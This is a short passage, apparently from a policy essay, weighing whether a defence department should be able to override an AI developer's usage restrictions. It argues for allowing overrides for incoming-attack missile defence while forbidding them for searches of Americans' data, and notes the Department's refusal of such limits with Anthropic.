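An override is more difficult because the developer's control would then only record a prohibited use instead of blocking it. That may be acceptable for missile defence, where a wrong refusal could kill the people on a base within minutes. It is much less acceptable for domestic surveillance, where the Department can usually wait a few days for a lawyer or a judge. The two sides could therefore allow overrides for incoming attacks and forbid them for searches of Americans' data. This would address Michael's most serious example and keep the surveillance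 limit, but the Department would still have to accept that limit, which it refused to do for Anthropic.
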